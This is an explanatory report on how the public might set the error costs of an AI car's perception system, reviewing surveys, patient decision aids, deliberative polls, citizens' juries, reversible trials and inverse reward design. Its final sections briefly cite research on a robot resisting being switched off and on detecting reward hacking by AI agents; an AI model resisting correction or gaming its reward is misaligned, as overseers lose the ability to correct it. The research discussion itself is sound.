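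Another study by Kay and colleagues suggests that imagined reactions can differ from real ones. They asked 22 people to rate the rain forecasts they used in Seattle, and then to rate imaginary forecasts of known accuracy. The participants found real forecasts more acceptable than imaginary ones of the same accuracy, and differences in accuracy affected their ratings of real forecasts less. This might mean that people tolerate more errors in daily life than they expect to. However, nobody had told them how accurate their own forecasts were, so they may not have noticed the differences, and the same would be true of many car owners.

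### Checking what people have understood

People can't judge their own understanding very well, so a survey has to test it. The most useful test is to have each participant predict the results of the costs she has set. She says whether her car will overlook more or fewer people than it would under the default setting, and whether it will make more or fewer needless stops. Then she sees the calculated result. If she was wrong, the survey briefly explains why (for instance, her high cost for false alarms outweighed her high cost for overlooking people), and she can keep or revise her costs.

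Research on consent forms supports such tests. In *Inform the uninformed*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023) cite a study in which 65% of people spent less than 30 seconds on an online form that should have taken about seven minutes. They also report that reviews covering more than 70 studies found only limited benefits from changes such as simpler wording and interactive features. However, they list testing people's knowledge before they sign as one of the effective measures.

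Xiao and colleagues tried a chatbot that goes through a consent form section by section and answers questions. In an experiment with 238 people, those who talked to the chatbot remembered and understood more than those who read the form. The experiment tested the chatbot as a whole, so the chatbot may have helped by answering questions or just by slowing people down.

The tests should ask about facts, not values. Caro-Burnett and Kaneko included three questions to catch careless respondents, in which a driver had hit three people to spare one or two others of the same age group. They flagged anyone who gave the driver three stars or more, and only about 65% of participants passed. In interviews during the pilot phase, a few people who had failed said they hadn't understood the task, and more said they had answered untruthfully because they feared being monitored. Still, a question with a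 morally correct answer could also exclude someone who really holds an unusual view. A factual question, such as "Which of these two cars stops more often?", avoids that risk.

A break before the revision gives people time to think of things they left out. One German participant wrote that "in retrospect one will notice criteria that one spontaneously did not consider". An open question such as "What is missing from this comparison?" also lets participants point out what the researchers forgot.

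### What patient decision aids achieve

The best evidence that such packages work comes from medicine. A patient decision aid is a leaflet, video or website that sets out the options and their likely results, and helps patients think about what matters to them. The Cochrane review of these aids, updated by Dawn Stacey and colleagues in 2024, systematically summarizes 209 trials with about 108,000 participants. Compared with usual care, the aids raised patients' knowledge by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. Patients who used them were nearly twice as likely to understand the risks accurately. They were also about 75% more likely to make an informed choice that matched their values, but they didn't regret their decisions any less.

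The gains in knowledge should carry over fairly well to error costs, since people learn facts about a car much as they learn facts about an operation. People's ideas of risk may become more accurate by even more than patients' do, because few people start with any idea of how a cost matrix works, while many patients have talked to a doctor or know someone who has had the treatment.

The figure for choices that match people's values is less certain to apply to setting error costs. A patient typically chooses for herself between two or three treatments whose effects clinical trials have measured. A person who sets error costs chooses among thousands of possible settings, much of the risk falls on strangers, and the measurements come from photographs. Researchers also have to ask patients what their values are to judge whether a choice matches them. If people make up their error costs on the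 spot, the values they state may be as unstable as their choices.

### Whether a display steers the answer

A critic could object that an outcome display replaces one bias with another, because its designer decides which errors to count, what range of settings to offer and how to word the result. "This setting misses 73 more people" and "this setting detects 75 people in 100 instead of 78" compare the same two systems from the German study, but the first sounds much more alarming.

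Yu and colleagues' experiment shows how hard it can be to tell a considered choice from the effect of a display. When participants picked the balance of errors they liked best, 29.4% chose the program in the middle of the range. They may have chosen it because it also made the fewest errors overall, or because the middle looked moderate. Shifting the range to put another program in the middle would have distinguished between the two explanations.

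The other control gives less support to the idea that people tend to choose the middle of the range, since 21.8% chose the smallest possible gap between the groups and 16.8% chose the fewest total errors, the two ends of the range. The displays had no consistent effect on trust in the algorithm, which rose for about 22% of participants and fell for 25%.

A survey can steer people even if it doesn't show them the outcomes. The German participants saw no results, but the separate screens and the unfamiliar scale still shaped their answers. A display should influence people through the facts it presents rather than through its design. It informs a participant if she changes her answer because she learns that her car would stop every few minutes, but misleads her if she changes it because the bar for needless stops is red.

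Survey teams can measure how presentation affects people's answers by varying it at random. Half the participants see how many people a setting misses, and half see how many it detects. The team also varies the order of the results, the colours and the starting position of the control. If the answers barely change, the team can trust them. If they change a lot, the team should report a range of estimates instead of a single number, and show later participants both wordings side by side.

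### A trial to compare the methods

It is still unknown whether any of these methods lead people to error costs they would stand by, but a single experiment could do much to answer this. It could use only three categories (person, vehicle and road) to keep the task manageable. These have six error costs and five free ratios, so comparisons would take at most 30 questions. The experiment would give everyone the same introduction and randomly assign each participant to one of three groups.

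- **Costs only:** participants set the six costs with sliders and see no results, as in the German survey.
- **Costs with a display:** participants use the same sliders, predict the result, see the number of overlooked people and needless stops, and can revise their costs as often as they like.
- **Comparisons only:** participants choose between pairs of results, and the computer infers the costs.

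The researchers would then measure three things, starting with whether participants can predict what a setting does. To be fair to all groups, the question should be about a change that none of them has tried, such as doubling the penalty for mistaking a vehicle for a person.

Another test is whether people give the same answer two weeks later. The researchers should compare how the car behaves under the two settings rather than the numbers themselves, because very different numbers can produce almost the same behavior. They could count how many objects in a set of test videos the two settings label differently.

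Finally, each participant would see the results of three unlabelled settings on videos from a new city and pick the one she preferred. The three would be her own setting, the equal-cost rule and the setting of a randomly chosen participant. People who picked at random would choose their own a third of the time. If the group that set costs without seeing results did no better than that, the costs they set would not have reflected what they wanted. The comparisons group has an advantage because it has practised the same task, so everyone should also judge the three settings after a few simulated drives.

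The trial wouldn't have to be very large. If 50% of one group and 65% of another predict correctly, about 170 people per group give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Three groups would need about 510 people, slightly fewer than took part in the German survey, plus some extra to allow for those who don't come back after two weeks.

The groups might well do best on different measures. Participants who only compared results might endorse their setting most often but be unable to predict what changing it would do. Their method would then suit a regulator who wants advice on a fixed setting. It would suit a car owner less well if she could adjust the setting later, because she would need to know what each adjustment does.

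## What deliberation adds and what it leaves out

In a trial like this one, each participant works alone. She can learn from a display that her answers would make the car stop every few minutes, but she can't ask an engineer why, hear a blind man explain how he crosses the road, or have a stranger point out a gap in her reasoning. Deliberation allows all of these, because people learn about a question and discuss it in a structured way before they give a judgement.

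Deliberation therefore adds more than information. Giving survey respondents more facts can improve their answers to the question that researchers chose, but people in a discussion can also dispute the question. For example, they can ask why they have to choose between missed pedestrians and needless stops when the car could drive more slowly. They also have to justify their answers to people who would bear more of the risk than they do.

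### Deliberative polls and citizens' juries

Ordinary opinion polls collect views that many respondents have never examined. The political scientist James Fishkin introduced the deliberative poll as a remedy.

1. The organisers recruit a random sample that resembles the population in background and opinions.
2. Participants fill in a questionnaire.
3. They receive a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal, which outside advisers have checked for balance.
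4. They discuss the proposals in small moderated groups and agree on questions for experts.
5. Experts who disagree with one another answer the questions in front of everyone.
6. Participants fill in the questionnaire again.

A control group often fills in both questionnaires without attending, so the organisers don't mistake the effect of a news story for the effect of the event.

Revel and Pénigaud (2025) explain in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that the result is an estimate of what the public would think if it had a better opportunity to consider the matter. This takes a large sample. With 319 participants, a result of 50% has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points.

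A citizens' jury, which the Jefferson Center in the United States developed in the 1970s, is smaller and usually longer. People without special knowledge of the subject spend several days hearing and questioning witnesses, then reach conclusions on a question of public policy. With 18 jurors, the margin of error would be about 23 percentage points, so a jury's vote is a poor estimate of percentages in the population. A jury is meant to show what ordinary people recommend once they know the evidence, and why.

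### Two juries on accuracy and explanation

*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes the jury experiment closest to the choice of error costs. In February 2019, 18 jurors in Manchester and another 18 in Coventry spent five days considering whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if this makes them less accurate. In each of four scenarios, the jurors chose between three systems: one that was less accurate than human experts but fully explained its decisions, one that was as accurate as the experts and partly explained them, and one that was more accurate than the experts but gave no explanation.

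| Scenario | Full explanation, lowest accuracy | Partial explanation, expert accuracy | No explanation, highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donor kidneys | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruiting staff | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The jurors' reasons help explain the pattern. A patient who gets a well-matched kidney hardly needs to know how the computer found it, and one juror compared getting such a match to winning the lottery. A rejected job applicant can use an explanation to do better next time, and several jurors also doubted that there is one best person for a job.

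Unlike the participants in the German survey, these jurors saw how well each system would perform. But they chose from preset options, and nobody built a system from their answers. The organisers had also set the accuracy levels to make the choices clear rather than to match real systems. The jurors voted on overall accuracy, so their votes don't show whether they would rather have a system that misses strokes or one that sends healthy people for treatment.

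The two juries had the same programme, evidence and facilitators, but they disagreed about recruitment. Manchester's jurors split evenly, with six votes for each system, while 14 of Coventry's 18 chose the middle one. If all 36 had voted independently, chance would produce a gap this wide only about 2% of the time, though this was the widest of four gaps, which makes it somewhat less surprising. But jurors don't vote independently, because one good argument can persuade a whole jury. For some purposes, the experiment therefore had a sample of two juries rather than 36 people, and a regulator who convened only one jury wouldn't know how much its verdict depended on who happened to speak.

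The choice of witnesses may also partly explain the gap between medicine and the other fields. In the medical scenarios, the jurors heard from people with a perspective close to the patients', including someone waiting for a kidney. In the other scenarios, they heard from recruiters and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems, but not from anyone the systems would be used to assess. Van der Veer and colleagues list this as a limitation of the study.

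### Forums on AI glasses and AI agents

Since 2023, Meta and Stanford University have organised the largest deliberative polls on AI. In November 2025, 319 Americans discussed AI glasses, which Meta sells. One question was whether the glasses should decide by themselves what to record (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026).

Opposition to this rose from 54.7% to 72.7%. Support fell by only about two points, while the share of people who didn't know or didn't answer fell by more than nine, so much of the change probably came from people forming an opinion for the first time. A compromise would let the glasses choose what to record but have them ask permission first. Support for it and opposition to it both grew by a few points and its average rating stayed the same, so discussion helped people take a side but didn't bring the two sides closer.

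Participants also answered factual questions before and after the event.

| Question | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| What frontier AI is | 51.2% | 78.7% |
| What AI wearables are | 46.1% | 60.3% |
| What a language model's "hallucinations" are | 38.4% | 55.0% |
| How AI models learn | 40.0% | 47.2% |
| What data language models use | 12.0% | 13.4% |

People learned the vocabulary but not much about how the technology works. That may not matter for deciding whether glasses should film strangers, but it would matter for setting error costs. In the German survey, participants knew what a pedestrian was but misunderstood how the system would use their answers.

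The control group neither read the briefing nor joined a discussion, so even a full comparison with it couldn't separate what people learned from the briefing from what they learned from each other. A well-written briefing alone might have produced some of the gains.

A second forum that month dealt with AI agents. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that 503 people in the United States and India took part, with Microsoft, PayPal and four other companies as partners. Participants liked agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance, but became more open to those uses if the agent had to get approval before completing an action. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026), they also wanted agents to ask users about their culture instead of guessing it from location or language.

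Neither forum's organisers describe showing participants what a product built on their answers would do. An hour's demonstration could have shown participants that someone who wants an agent to ask before every payment might reconsider after approving thirty in a day, or might stop reading the requests by the tenth.

Others have used similar methods on different subjects. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports on discussions of Colorado's law on algorithms that make decisions about people, with 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* covers six online dialogues held in 2025 with more than 10,000 people in over 70 countries. Participants widely supported explanations and a right of appeal, but such measures are easier to support when nobody has to say how many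 extra errors they would accept in exchange.

### Separating values from predictions

In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Saffron Huang and colleagues used public input to train a language model. Members of the public proposed principles for a "constitution", and a language model then judged behaviour against them. The public proposed these principles before training, so they couldn't see how the finished model would behave.

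Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) find in *Chain of Alignment* that this is hard to predict even for specialists, because some principles are vague. If a principle is to choose the response with the most good qualities, the model has to decide what counts as good, and the public loses that power again.

They also identify a problem that closely matches the German survey. When people judge a chatbot's reply to someone in a health crisis, they may want whatever gives that person the best chance of survival. But their rating also depends on their prediction of which reply that is, and the prediction may be wrong. The outsiders in the German survey presumably wanted fewer missed pedestrians and predicted that high costs would achieve this.

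Konya and colleagues therefore divide the work between the public and experts. For three types of question about mental health, about 300 Americans discussed what a chatbot should achieve. GPT-4 drafted objectives from their statements, seven mental health experts refined them, and another 300 or so people voted on them. The experts then wrote rules of behaviour they expected to serve those objectives. At least 96% of the public supported each set of objectives, compared with 76% for a policy on chatbot behaviour from an earlier process.

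The experts agreed less about the rules. They rated how each rule would affect each objective, and the average rating was 0.35 on a scale from −1 (all expected it to hurt) to 1 (all expected it to help). If no expert expected a rule to do harm, about a third expected it to help with a given objective and the rest expected no effect. The public voted on objectives and never saw the replies that would result from them.

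For a car, this division of labour would help by sparing people the cost matrix. But almost everyone would endorse both "overlook fewer people" and "stop less often when nobody is there". They would disagree about how much of one to give up for the other, and engineers can't settle that with predictions. Near-unanimous objectives may have been easy to find because people didn't have to rank them against each other. A panel on error costs has to ask its members about the trade-off itself, described in terms of results.

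### When discussion changes what a question means

In *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism*, Mushkani (2026) had Montréal residents judge photographs of streets by criteria such as accessibility and inclusivity, first alone and then in groups after discussing the same pictures. The group ratings weren't simply averages of the individual ones. In several cases, people had come to read a criterion differently or noticed things in the picture they had overlooked. With 12 people in three groups, the study is too small to show how often this happens elsewhere.

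A regulator shouldn't treat private ratings and answers given after discussion as interchangeable. If half the members of a panel take "overlooking a person" to mean hitting someone and the rest think of a momentary mislabelling, averaging their private ratings combines answers to two different questions. A five-minute discussion would expose the misunderstanding, and the group's later answers would at least refer to the same thing.

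*Informing research priorities for distributed acoustic sensing* (Dalgleish, Mestre and colleagues, 2026) describes three workshops in which 48 residents of London and Hampshire spent 11 hours on a technology that turns fibre-optic cables into vibration sensors. The technology can already find leaking pipes and track whales, but its uses in cities are unsettled. The residents talked at length about surveillance but often gave it low priority as a subject for research, so someone who saw only the votes could have concluded that they didn't mind it. One explanation for the votes is that the residents took "priority" to mean support for surveillance, when the researchers also meant research into preventing it.

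Mushkani's project also suggests letting people decline to choose. In 2,100 comparisons of computer-generated street scenes, residents picked "neutral" 52.4% of the time, and did so more often when the images were alike or left out something important. If the researchers had forced a choice, they would have recorded more than a thousand preferences that residents didn't have.

### Looking for harms that nobody has listed

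A display counts only the harms its designers thought of, so a panel needs a way to look for others. One way is to have participants write short scenarios set in a future where the technology is in everyday use. Dalgleish and colleagues had people invent science-fiction worlds, and judged that the exercise helped them explore consequences without needing technical knowledge.

In another method, which the psychologist Gary Klein named the premortem, a facilitator asks everyone to imagine that the project has already failed and write down why. Members who would feel disloyal raising doubts about the plan can do so as part of the exercise. Everyone writes alone first because the first person to speak would otherwise set the topic for the group.

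Organisers can also invite the people most likely to suffer the harm. In the forum on glasses, most participants wanted the wearer to direct every recording. But some pointed out that a person with a disability may need the glasses to interpret her surroundings all the time, and would have to keep granting permission. Someone who needs such help would probably raise this problem early in the discussion.

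It is much less certain whether these methods find harms that experts have missed. The British residents asked about hacking, state overreach and the energy needed to store the data. The researchers had deliberately told them about uses at sea and little about uses in cities, so the residents worked out a good deal by themselves. But specialists were already pursuing several of the residents' research ideas. The report also lists harms to privacy and the environment among the technology's dangers, but Dalgleish and colleagues published it after the workshops, so we can't tell from it which of those dangers they had in mind beforehand.

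Similarly, one English juror noticed that data about kidney transplants come mostly from patients who were well enough to have one, which could disadvantage sicker people. This is a good point, but one statisticians know well. In the evidence so far, lay people have found harms that experts would recognise, which is useful when the experts in charge have forgotten them.

It would be easy to add to any panel a proper test of whether it finds harms that engineers miss. Before the first session, the engineers would list every harm they can think of and seal the list. Afterwards, independent judges who don't know where each harm came from would rate how likely and how serious it is. The panel's contribution would be the harms that appear only on its list and that the judges take seriously.

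### Objections to relying on a panel

Revel and Pénigaud point out that participants in a deliberative poll still decide between options that others have set. They may refine their views on three kinds of glasses when they would have preferred none. The briefing can also influence their opinions. In all ten national samples that Meta and Stanford surveyed between 2023 and 2025, the share of people who thought AI had a positive effect on their lives was 1 to 12 percentage points higher after the event than before. People may fear AI less once they know more about it, but a company that sells AI organised these events, and materials slightly too favourable to AI would produce the same pattern. In the forum on glasses, 20% of participants agreed that the discussion software sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions.

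Organisers can take some steps to limit bias. The English juries had three independent overseers who checked the materials for bias, and the people who ran the juries didn't analyse what the jurors said. A stronger check would be to have a carmaker and a pedestrians' association each write a briefing, and give each briefing to half the groups. If the two halves reach very different conclusions, the result reflects the briefings more than the public's views. Participants should also be able to add their own options.

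A changed opinion isn't necessarily a better one. People may give way to a confident speaker or tire of arguing, and some of the best-informed members may not change their minds, so the number who do is a poor measure of success. A panel on how an AI system should err can use the same test as a survey, checking whether members have become better at predicting what a setting will do.

The objection about consent is the hardest to answer. A deliberative poll estimates what the public would think under conditions it hasn't experienced. A pedestrian who never heard the witnesses hasn't agreed to the setting, and she may well be angry that 48 strangers chose it after a weekend of deliberation. Revel and Pénigaud argue against using such results, or the newer AI-generated summaries of public opinion, for binding decisions, and compare them to a compass rather than a fixed marker. If a panel only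 advises the regulator and publishes its reasons, people who weren't there can at least judge whether those reasons would have convinced them.

Discussion also can't reveal anything that nobody present can conceive of. Twelve wise citizens in 1900 could have discussed radium treatments for a month without mentioning radiation sickness. Deliberation pools what the members know, so it helps to include a wider range of members and to hear from witnesses who have seen similar systems fail, but more discussion beyond that doesn't help.

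### Two days on the car's error costs

*Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (Yang and Bachmann, 2025) describes a committee that combined discussion with a display of outcomes. In April 2024, 35 residents of the Swiss city of Winterthur met to divide 381,500 Swiss francs among cultural projects. They had already voted online. An algorithm gave each voter an equal share of the budget and spent it only on projects that voter had supported. The committee could change the total budget on a screen and immediately see which projects would get money. It let the algorithm allocate half the budget, which funded 18 projects, and chose another 17 by discussion.

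A regulator could run a panel on error costs in much the same way. It might invite 48 people at random, with some places reserved for blind pedestrians, wheelchair users and cyclists. Before they arrive, engineers would prepare an outcome display from many hours of street video and seal their list of harms.

On the first morning, before any briefing, each member sets penalties for mistaking people, vehicles and road for one another, and predicts whether the resulting car will overlook more or fewer people than the default. The members then see how the car would behave with their penalties. A member who gave every error the maximum penalty finds that her car behaves exactly like the default. An engineer explains why, and since others will have made the same mistake, nobody needs to feel embarrassed.

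After lunch the members hear from a blind pedestrian, a bus driver, an accident surgeon and an engineer from a car company. They then look at four settings. The figures here are invented and are for 100,000 kilometres of city driving.

| Setting | People overlooked | Needless stops | Extra stops per person no longer overlooked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 60 | – |
| B | 6 | 200 | 23 |
| C | 4 | 700 | 250 |
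| D | 3 | 3,000 | 2,300 |

The last column compares each setting with the one above it. Moving from A to B spares six people but adds 140 stops, about 23 for each person spared. Moving from C to D spares one person but adds 2,300 stops. Many members will have started the day believing that no number of stops could outweigh sparing a person. They can now discuss whether they still believe this when the car brakes with nobody in its way every 33 kilometres.

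They first discuss this with people who gave similar answers, and later in mixed groups. Yang and Bachmann used this order in Winterthur so that people in the minority could define their interests before talking with the majority. Here it would let the blind members work out together what they need from a car they can't see coming.

Each group hands in questions at the end of the day. Suppose the bus driver's evidence has made people wonder what happens behind a car that stops for no reason. Overnight, the engineers review the video and find another vehicle close behind in one stop out of ten. They add a column to the table, with 6 such stops for setting A, 20 for B, 70 for C and 300 for D. The next morning, the groups can see that a needless stop could cause a collision from behind as well as spill coffee.

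The second day starts with a premortem. The facilitator asks everyone to imagine that it is three years later and the regulator has just withdrawn the setting the panel recommended, and to write down what happened. The groups compare their explanations before the engineers open their sealed list. Any harm that is on neither the list nor the display gets a column too if someone can measure it from the video. Otherwise, the panel describes it in its report.

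Members then set their costs again, see the results, and revise the costs as often as they like. In the afternoon they vote on the four settings by secret ballot, with the labels removed and "I can't decide" as an option. They also repeat the prediction task from the first morning, with a change of costs they haven't tried.

Suppose that 4 members choose A, 27 choose B, 12 choose C, nobody chooses D and 5 can't decide. If only the number of people overlooked and the number of needless stops mattered to them, everyone who chose B would be treating an overlooked person as between

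$$\frac{200-60}{12-6} \approx 23 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{700-200}{6-4} = 250$$

times as bad as a needless stop. Those who chose C put it between 250 and 2,300. This is less precise than a slider, but every member has seen what her choice leads to. The regulator should get the ranges along with the votes, the reasons on each side and a statement from anyone who thinks the panel got it wrong. The blind members might all be among the 12 who chose C, for instance, which the regulator couldn't learn from the total.

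The British panel cost about £23,800 for 48 people, or nearly £500 each, before staff time. To find out whether the discussion is worth the money, the regulator could give another 48 people the same briefing, videos and displays at home, with no discussion. Groups of this size would reliably reveal only a difference of roughly 27 percentage points or more in the prediction task, and people who talk to each other are a less informative sample than people who don't, so a firm answer would take several panels. If the people at home predicted just as well and chose the same settings for the same reasons, the regulator could drop the discussion and save the cost of the venue.

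## Provisional choices for consequences nobody foresees

The panel of 48 could do everything right and still recommend a setting with an effect that none of its members foresaw. Everyone would have to live with that effect if the setting were permanent. But if the regulator can withdraw the setting, the members don't need to foresee every consequence, as long as somebody notices the bad ones in time.

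### What it is worth to be able to switch back

Suppose a regulator compares two settings over ten years. Setting A is familiar and yields 10 points of benefit every year. Setting B yields 12 points a year, or nothing if it has a hidden flaw. The first year reveals whether the flaw exists. Let $q$ be the probability that it does.

If the choice is permanent, A yields 100 points in total, while B yields 120 without the flaw and 0 with it. On average, B is better if

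$$120(1-q) > 100,$$

which means that $q$ has to be below 1/6. If the regulator can go back to A after the first year, a flaw costs only that year, and the remaining nine years of A still yield 90 points. B is then better if

$$120(1-q) + 90q > 100,$$

so $q$ only has to be below 2/3. With a 50% chance of a flaw, B yields 60 points on average as a permanent choice and 105 as a trial.

The trial loses much of this advantage if the flaw takes longer to show. If the regulator takes $k$ years to notice it, the limit is $2/(2+k)$. That is 1/3 for four years and 1/6 for ten, the same as for a permanent choice, because a regulator who notices nothing until the end gains nothing from being able to reverse the choice.

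The calculation also assumes that switching back repairs the damage. If the flaw does lasting harm worth 170 points in the first year, on top of the lost benefit, the limit falls from 2/3 to 1/10, even though the regulator can still switch back.

Nobody knows $q$ either, though a rough estimate may be enough when switching back is possible. Someone who can only say that the chance of a flaw is between 10% and 50% can't decide whether to adopt B permanently, but she should try it if she can go back. Even such a range is a guess when no one has imagined that kind of flaw.

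The most serious limit is that the calculations combine everyone's benefits. A pedestrian whom the car hits in the first year gets nothing from the nine good years that follow, and she can't undo her injury by withdrawing.

### Consent that people can change

Medical researchers have developed a form of consent for projects whose later course is unknown. Donors who give a biobank broad consent to unspecified studies can often only stay in or withdraw. Kaye, Whitley and colleagues (2014), in *Dynamic consent*, proposed an online interface through which donors can keep changing what they allow. A donor might accept all cancer research, ask the biobank to contact her about each genetic study, and refuse commercial projects. Encryption ties her choices to her data, so researchers at other laboratories can see what she has permitted.

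Partial withdrawal is the most useful feature for someone who configures an AI system. Kaye and colleagues think donors may be less likely to leave a biobank if they can object to one kind of research and stay for the rest. Similarly, a car owner could get a monthly report on what her setting has done, including how many needless stops it caused and where, and then change how the car behaves on motorways but not in town.

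Letting a car owner revise her setting through an interface works well for effects on her own comfort. But someone has to discover an unforeseen effect before the interface can show it to her, and pedestrians have no access to the interface. Unlike a biobank donor, who decides about her own tissue, a car owner who revises her setting also changes other people's risk.

### Introducing a setting as an experiment

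The philosopher van de Poel addresses risks to the public in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015). He starts from a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know its social effects. By the time they know the effects, they depend on the technology too much to change it easily. Most attempts to escape the dilemma try to predict the effects better, but van de Poel recommends introducing the technology gradually and learning from what happens. He regards any new technology as an experiment on society and asks only whether people conduct it responsibly.

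He rejects informed consent as the test of whether such an experiment is acceptable because it is difficult to find everyone affected, any one of them could veto the experiment, and the information a rational person would need may not exist yet. He therefore takes the requirements of three codes for research on human beings (the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and the American Common Rule), sorts them under the usual principles of medical ethics, and rewrites them as sixteen conditions for technology.

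| Principle | Conditions |
|---|---|
| **Avoiding harm** | Other reasonable ways to learn about the risks are exhausted; someone monitors the effects while respecting privacy; those in charge can and will adapt or stop the experiment; they contain risks, expand in deliberate steps, avoid getting locked in to the technology, and don't weaken society's ability to cope with surprises |
| **Doing good** | It is reasonable to expect social benefits; responsibilities are clear |
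| **Respecting autonomy** | The people affected are informed, can influence the experiment and can withdraw from it; a democratically legitimate body has approved it |
| **Justice** | Vulnerable people are protected, left out or particularly benefit; hazards and benefits are fairly distributed; harm is reversed or, if that is impossible, compensated |

Approval by a legitimate body takes the place of individual consent. Van de Poel adds the conditions about influence, withdrawal and justice because a majority might sacrifice a few people for everyone else's benefit. He allows a strong enough moral reason to override any condition, and doesn't intend the list as a checklist. This flexibility is sensible, but a manufacturer could abuse it by claiming a strong reason whenever a condition is expensive. A regulator would do better to decide before the trial which conditions it will not waive.

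Pedestrians can't withdraw from the trial unless they stay at home, so the other conditions have to protect them better. This could mean a small trial area, a low speed limit, and compensation that doesn't require an injured person to prove that the setting was at fault.

Suppose the regulator tries out the setting that most of the imaginary panel chose, under which a car overlooks 6 people per 100,000 kilometres. It allows 100 cars in one city to use the setting for a year, or 5 million kilometres if each car drives 50,000. After that, the cars return to the old setting unless the regulator renews its permission. Without this rule, a busy regulator could make the setting permanent by doing nothing.

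Somebody then has to monitor the outcomes. A car can't count the people it overlooks, so reviewers have to check a sample of the recorded video. Waiting for injuries would be cruel, and the regulator would learn little from it. If the setting causes one serious injury every 10 million kilometres, the chance of no such injury during the whole trial is $e^{-0.5}$, or about 61%. Overlooked people, hard stops and near misses happen often enough for the regulator to learn something from them within months.

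The regulator should also set triggers for a review before it sees any results. One trigger could be 12 overlooked people within 100,000 kilometres, twice the expected number. If the setting works as expected, chance alone would produce such a count in about 2% of these stretches, or roughly one false alarm in the year. But if the true rate has doubled, any one stretch would reach the trigger only about 54% of the time. Counting over 500,000 kilometres, with a trigger of 42, would detect a doubling about 99% of the time, but the warning would come later. A trigger is a threshold like the car's own, so the regulator has to decide how much worse it is to overlook a dangerous setting than to review a safe one.

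The regulator needs an open channel for pedestrians, bus drivers and hospitals to complain about harms it doesn't count. It also needs a rule that any serious harm missing from the list leads to a review, even if it has happened only once.

A review achieves little if nobody can act on it. The regulator should name a body that can change the setting in every car within a day. The manufacturer shouldn't hold this power alone, because it loses money when it stops a trial. Consultation then has to continue, with real figures replacing the panel's invented ones. Half the panel's members could be new, since those who recommended the setting may be reluctant to admit a mistake.

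### Treating a stated cost as evidence

Between reviews, a system will meet situations never considered by the people who decided how serious each kind of error would be. Inverse reward design is a method for handling these situations. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain it with the example of an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to find its way across a map.

1. Alice writes a formula that gives the robot points for reaching a target and prefers dirt paths to grass. She has only dirt and grass in mind.
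2. The program considers many other formulas that she might have meant, including some with a large penalty for lava.
3. For each of them, it calculates how good the behaviour produced by her written formula would be *on the map she had in mind*. The better this behaviour is by a candidate formula, the more probable it is that she meant that candidate.
4. On a map without lava, a penalty for lava makes no difference to the route. Her formula is therefore no evidence that she doesn't mind lava.
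5. On a new map with lava, the program looks at the formulas that are still probable and picks the route whose worst score among them is highest. The robot goes around the lava.

The third step rests on the assumption that

$$P(\text{written} \mid \text{meant}) \propto e^{\beta V},$$

where $V$ is the value of the resulting behaviour by the formula she meant, and $\beta$ is how good she is at writing formulas. In simulations the method reliably avoided lava on simple maps, sometimes even when the robot had no sensor for it. It did worse when the robot first sorted each square into a known category, because the sorting made it harder for the program to find formulas that match the behaviour and to work out how uncertain it should be about them. A car's camera system also sorts what it sees into fixed categories, so that is the more relevant result.

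Error costs can be read in the same way. Suppose a driver thinking of city streets rates a missed person at 100 and a needless stop at 1. On a motorway, where a needless stop can cause a pile-up, she might rate one at 1 or at 50, and her original answer is consistent with either. The camera now detects a shape on the motorway with a 10% chance of being a person. Braking has an expected cost of at most 0.9 × 50 = 45, and carrying on has one of 0.1 × 100 = 10, so the cautious choice by this method is to carry on. But if she might also have meant a cost of 1,000 for missing a person at motorway speed, carrying on could have an expected cost of 0.1 × 1,000 = 100, and the cautious choice is to brake.

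The method still requires foresight, because someone has to write the list. It also works best when there is a safe option, such as the way around the lava, and a car in the fast lane may not have one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid an unexpected pot of gold.

The German survey also shows a weakness in inverse reward design, which assumes that the stated costs work well at least in the situations the chooser had in mind. The outsiders had city streets in mind, and their costs led to more missed pedestrians there. A program built on this assumption would treat that result as roughly what they wanted. People therefore need to see what their costs lead to in familiar situations before a system extends their answers to unfamiliar ones.

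Work on a related problem, inferring people's wishes from their behaviour, suggests that such mistakes can be serious. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that a wrong assumption about how people err did much more damage than the errors themselves. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proved that even a tiny mistake in the model of a person can lead to a large mistake about what she wants. In its experiments, though, the inferences improved as the model became more accurate.

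Later researchers have mostly tried to get more evidence from the chooser. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that buys flights. Alice adjusts its formula until it picks a 7-dollar nonstop flight, and never notices that she forgot to penalise overnight flights. Ordinary inverse reward design can't determine how much she dislikes them. The improved program has her choose between two formulas, one that would buy a 6-dollar overnight flight and one that would buy an 8-dollar daytime flight, and uses her answer to fill in the missing penalty. In tests, a few such questions worked better than a single formula, but the people answering were simulated, and "overnight" was already on the program's list of features.

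*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) describes a method in which designers write a separate formula for each environment and a program combines them. A survey on how serious different errors are could likewise use separate questions for city streets, motorways and heavy rain.

A system is also easier to correct if it is uncertain about what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) presents a mathematical model of a robot and a person who can switch it off. In the model, the robot has an incentive to let the person do so only if it is uncertain about its goal, and the incentive weakens if the person tends to make bad decisions. A provisional setting needs a system that accepts correction, since nobody can restore the old setting if the system works against the change.

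### Whether users notice bad results and adjust

Users of AI agents already make provisional choices routinely, giving an agent instructions and permissions and changing them after seeing what it does. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) compares a user's prompt to Alice's formula because both omit some of their author's requirements and the alternatives she rejected. If users reliably noticed the resulting failures, regulators could leave much of the monitoring to them.

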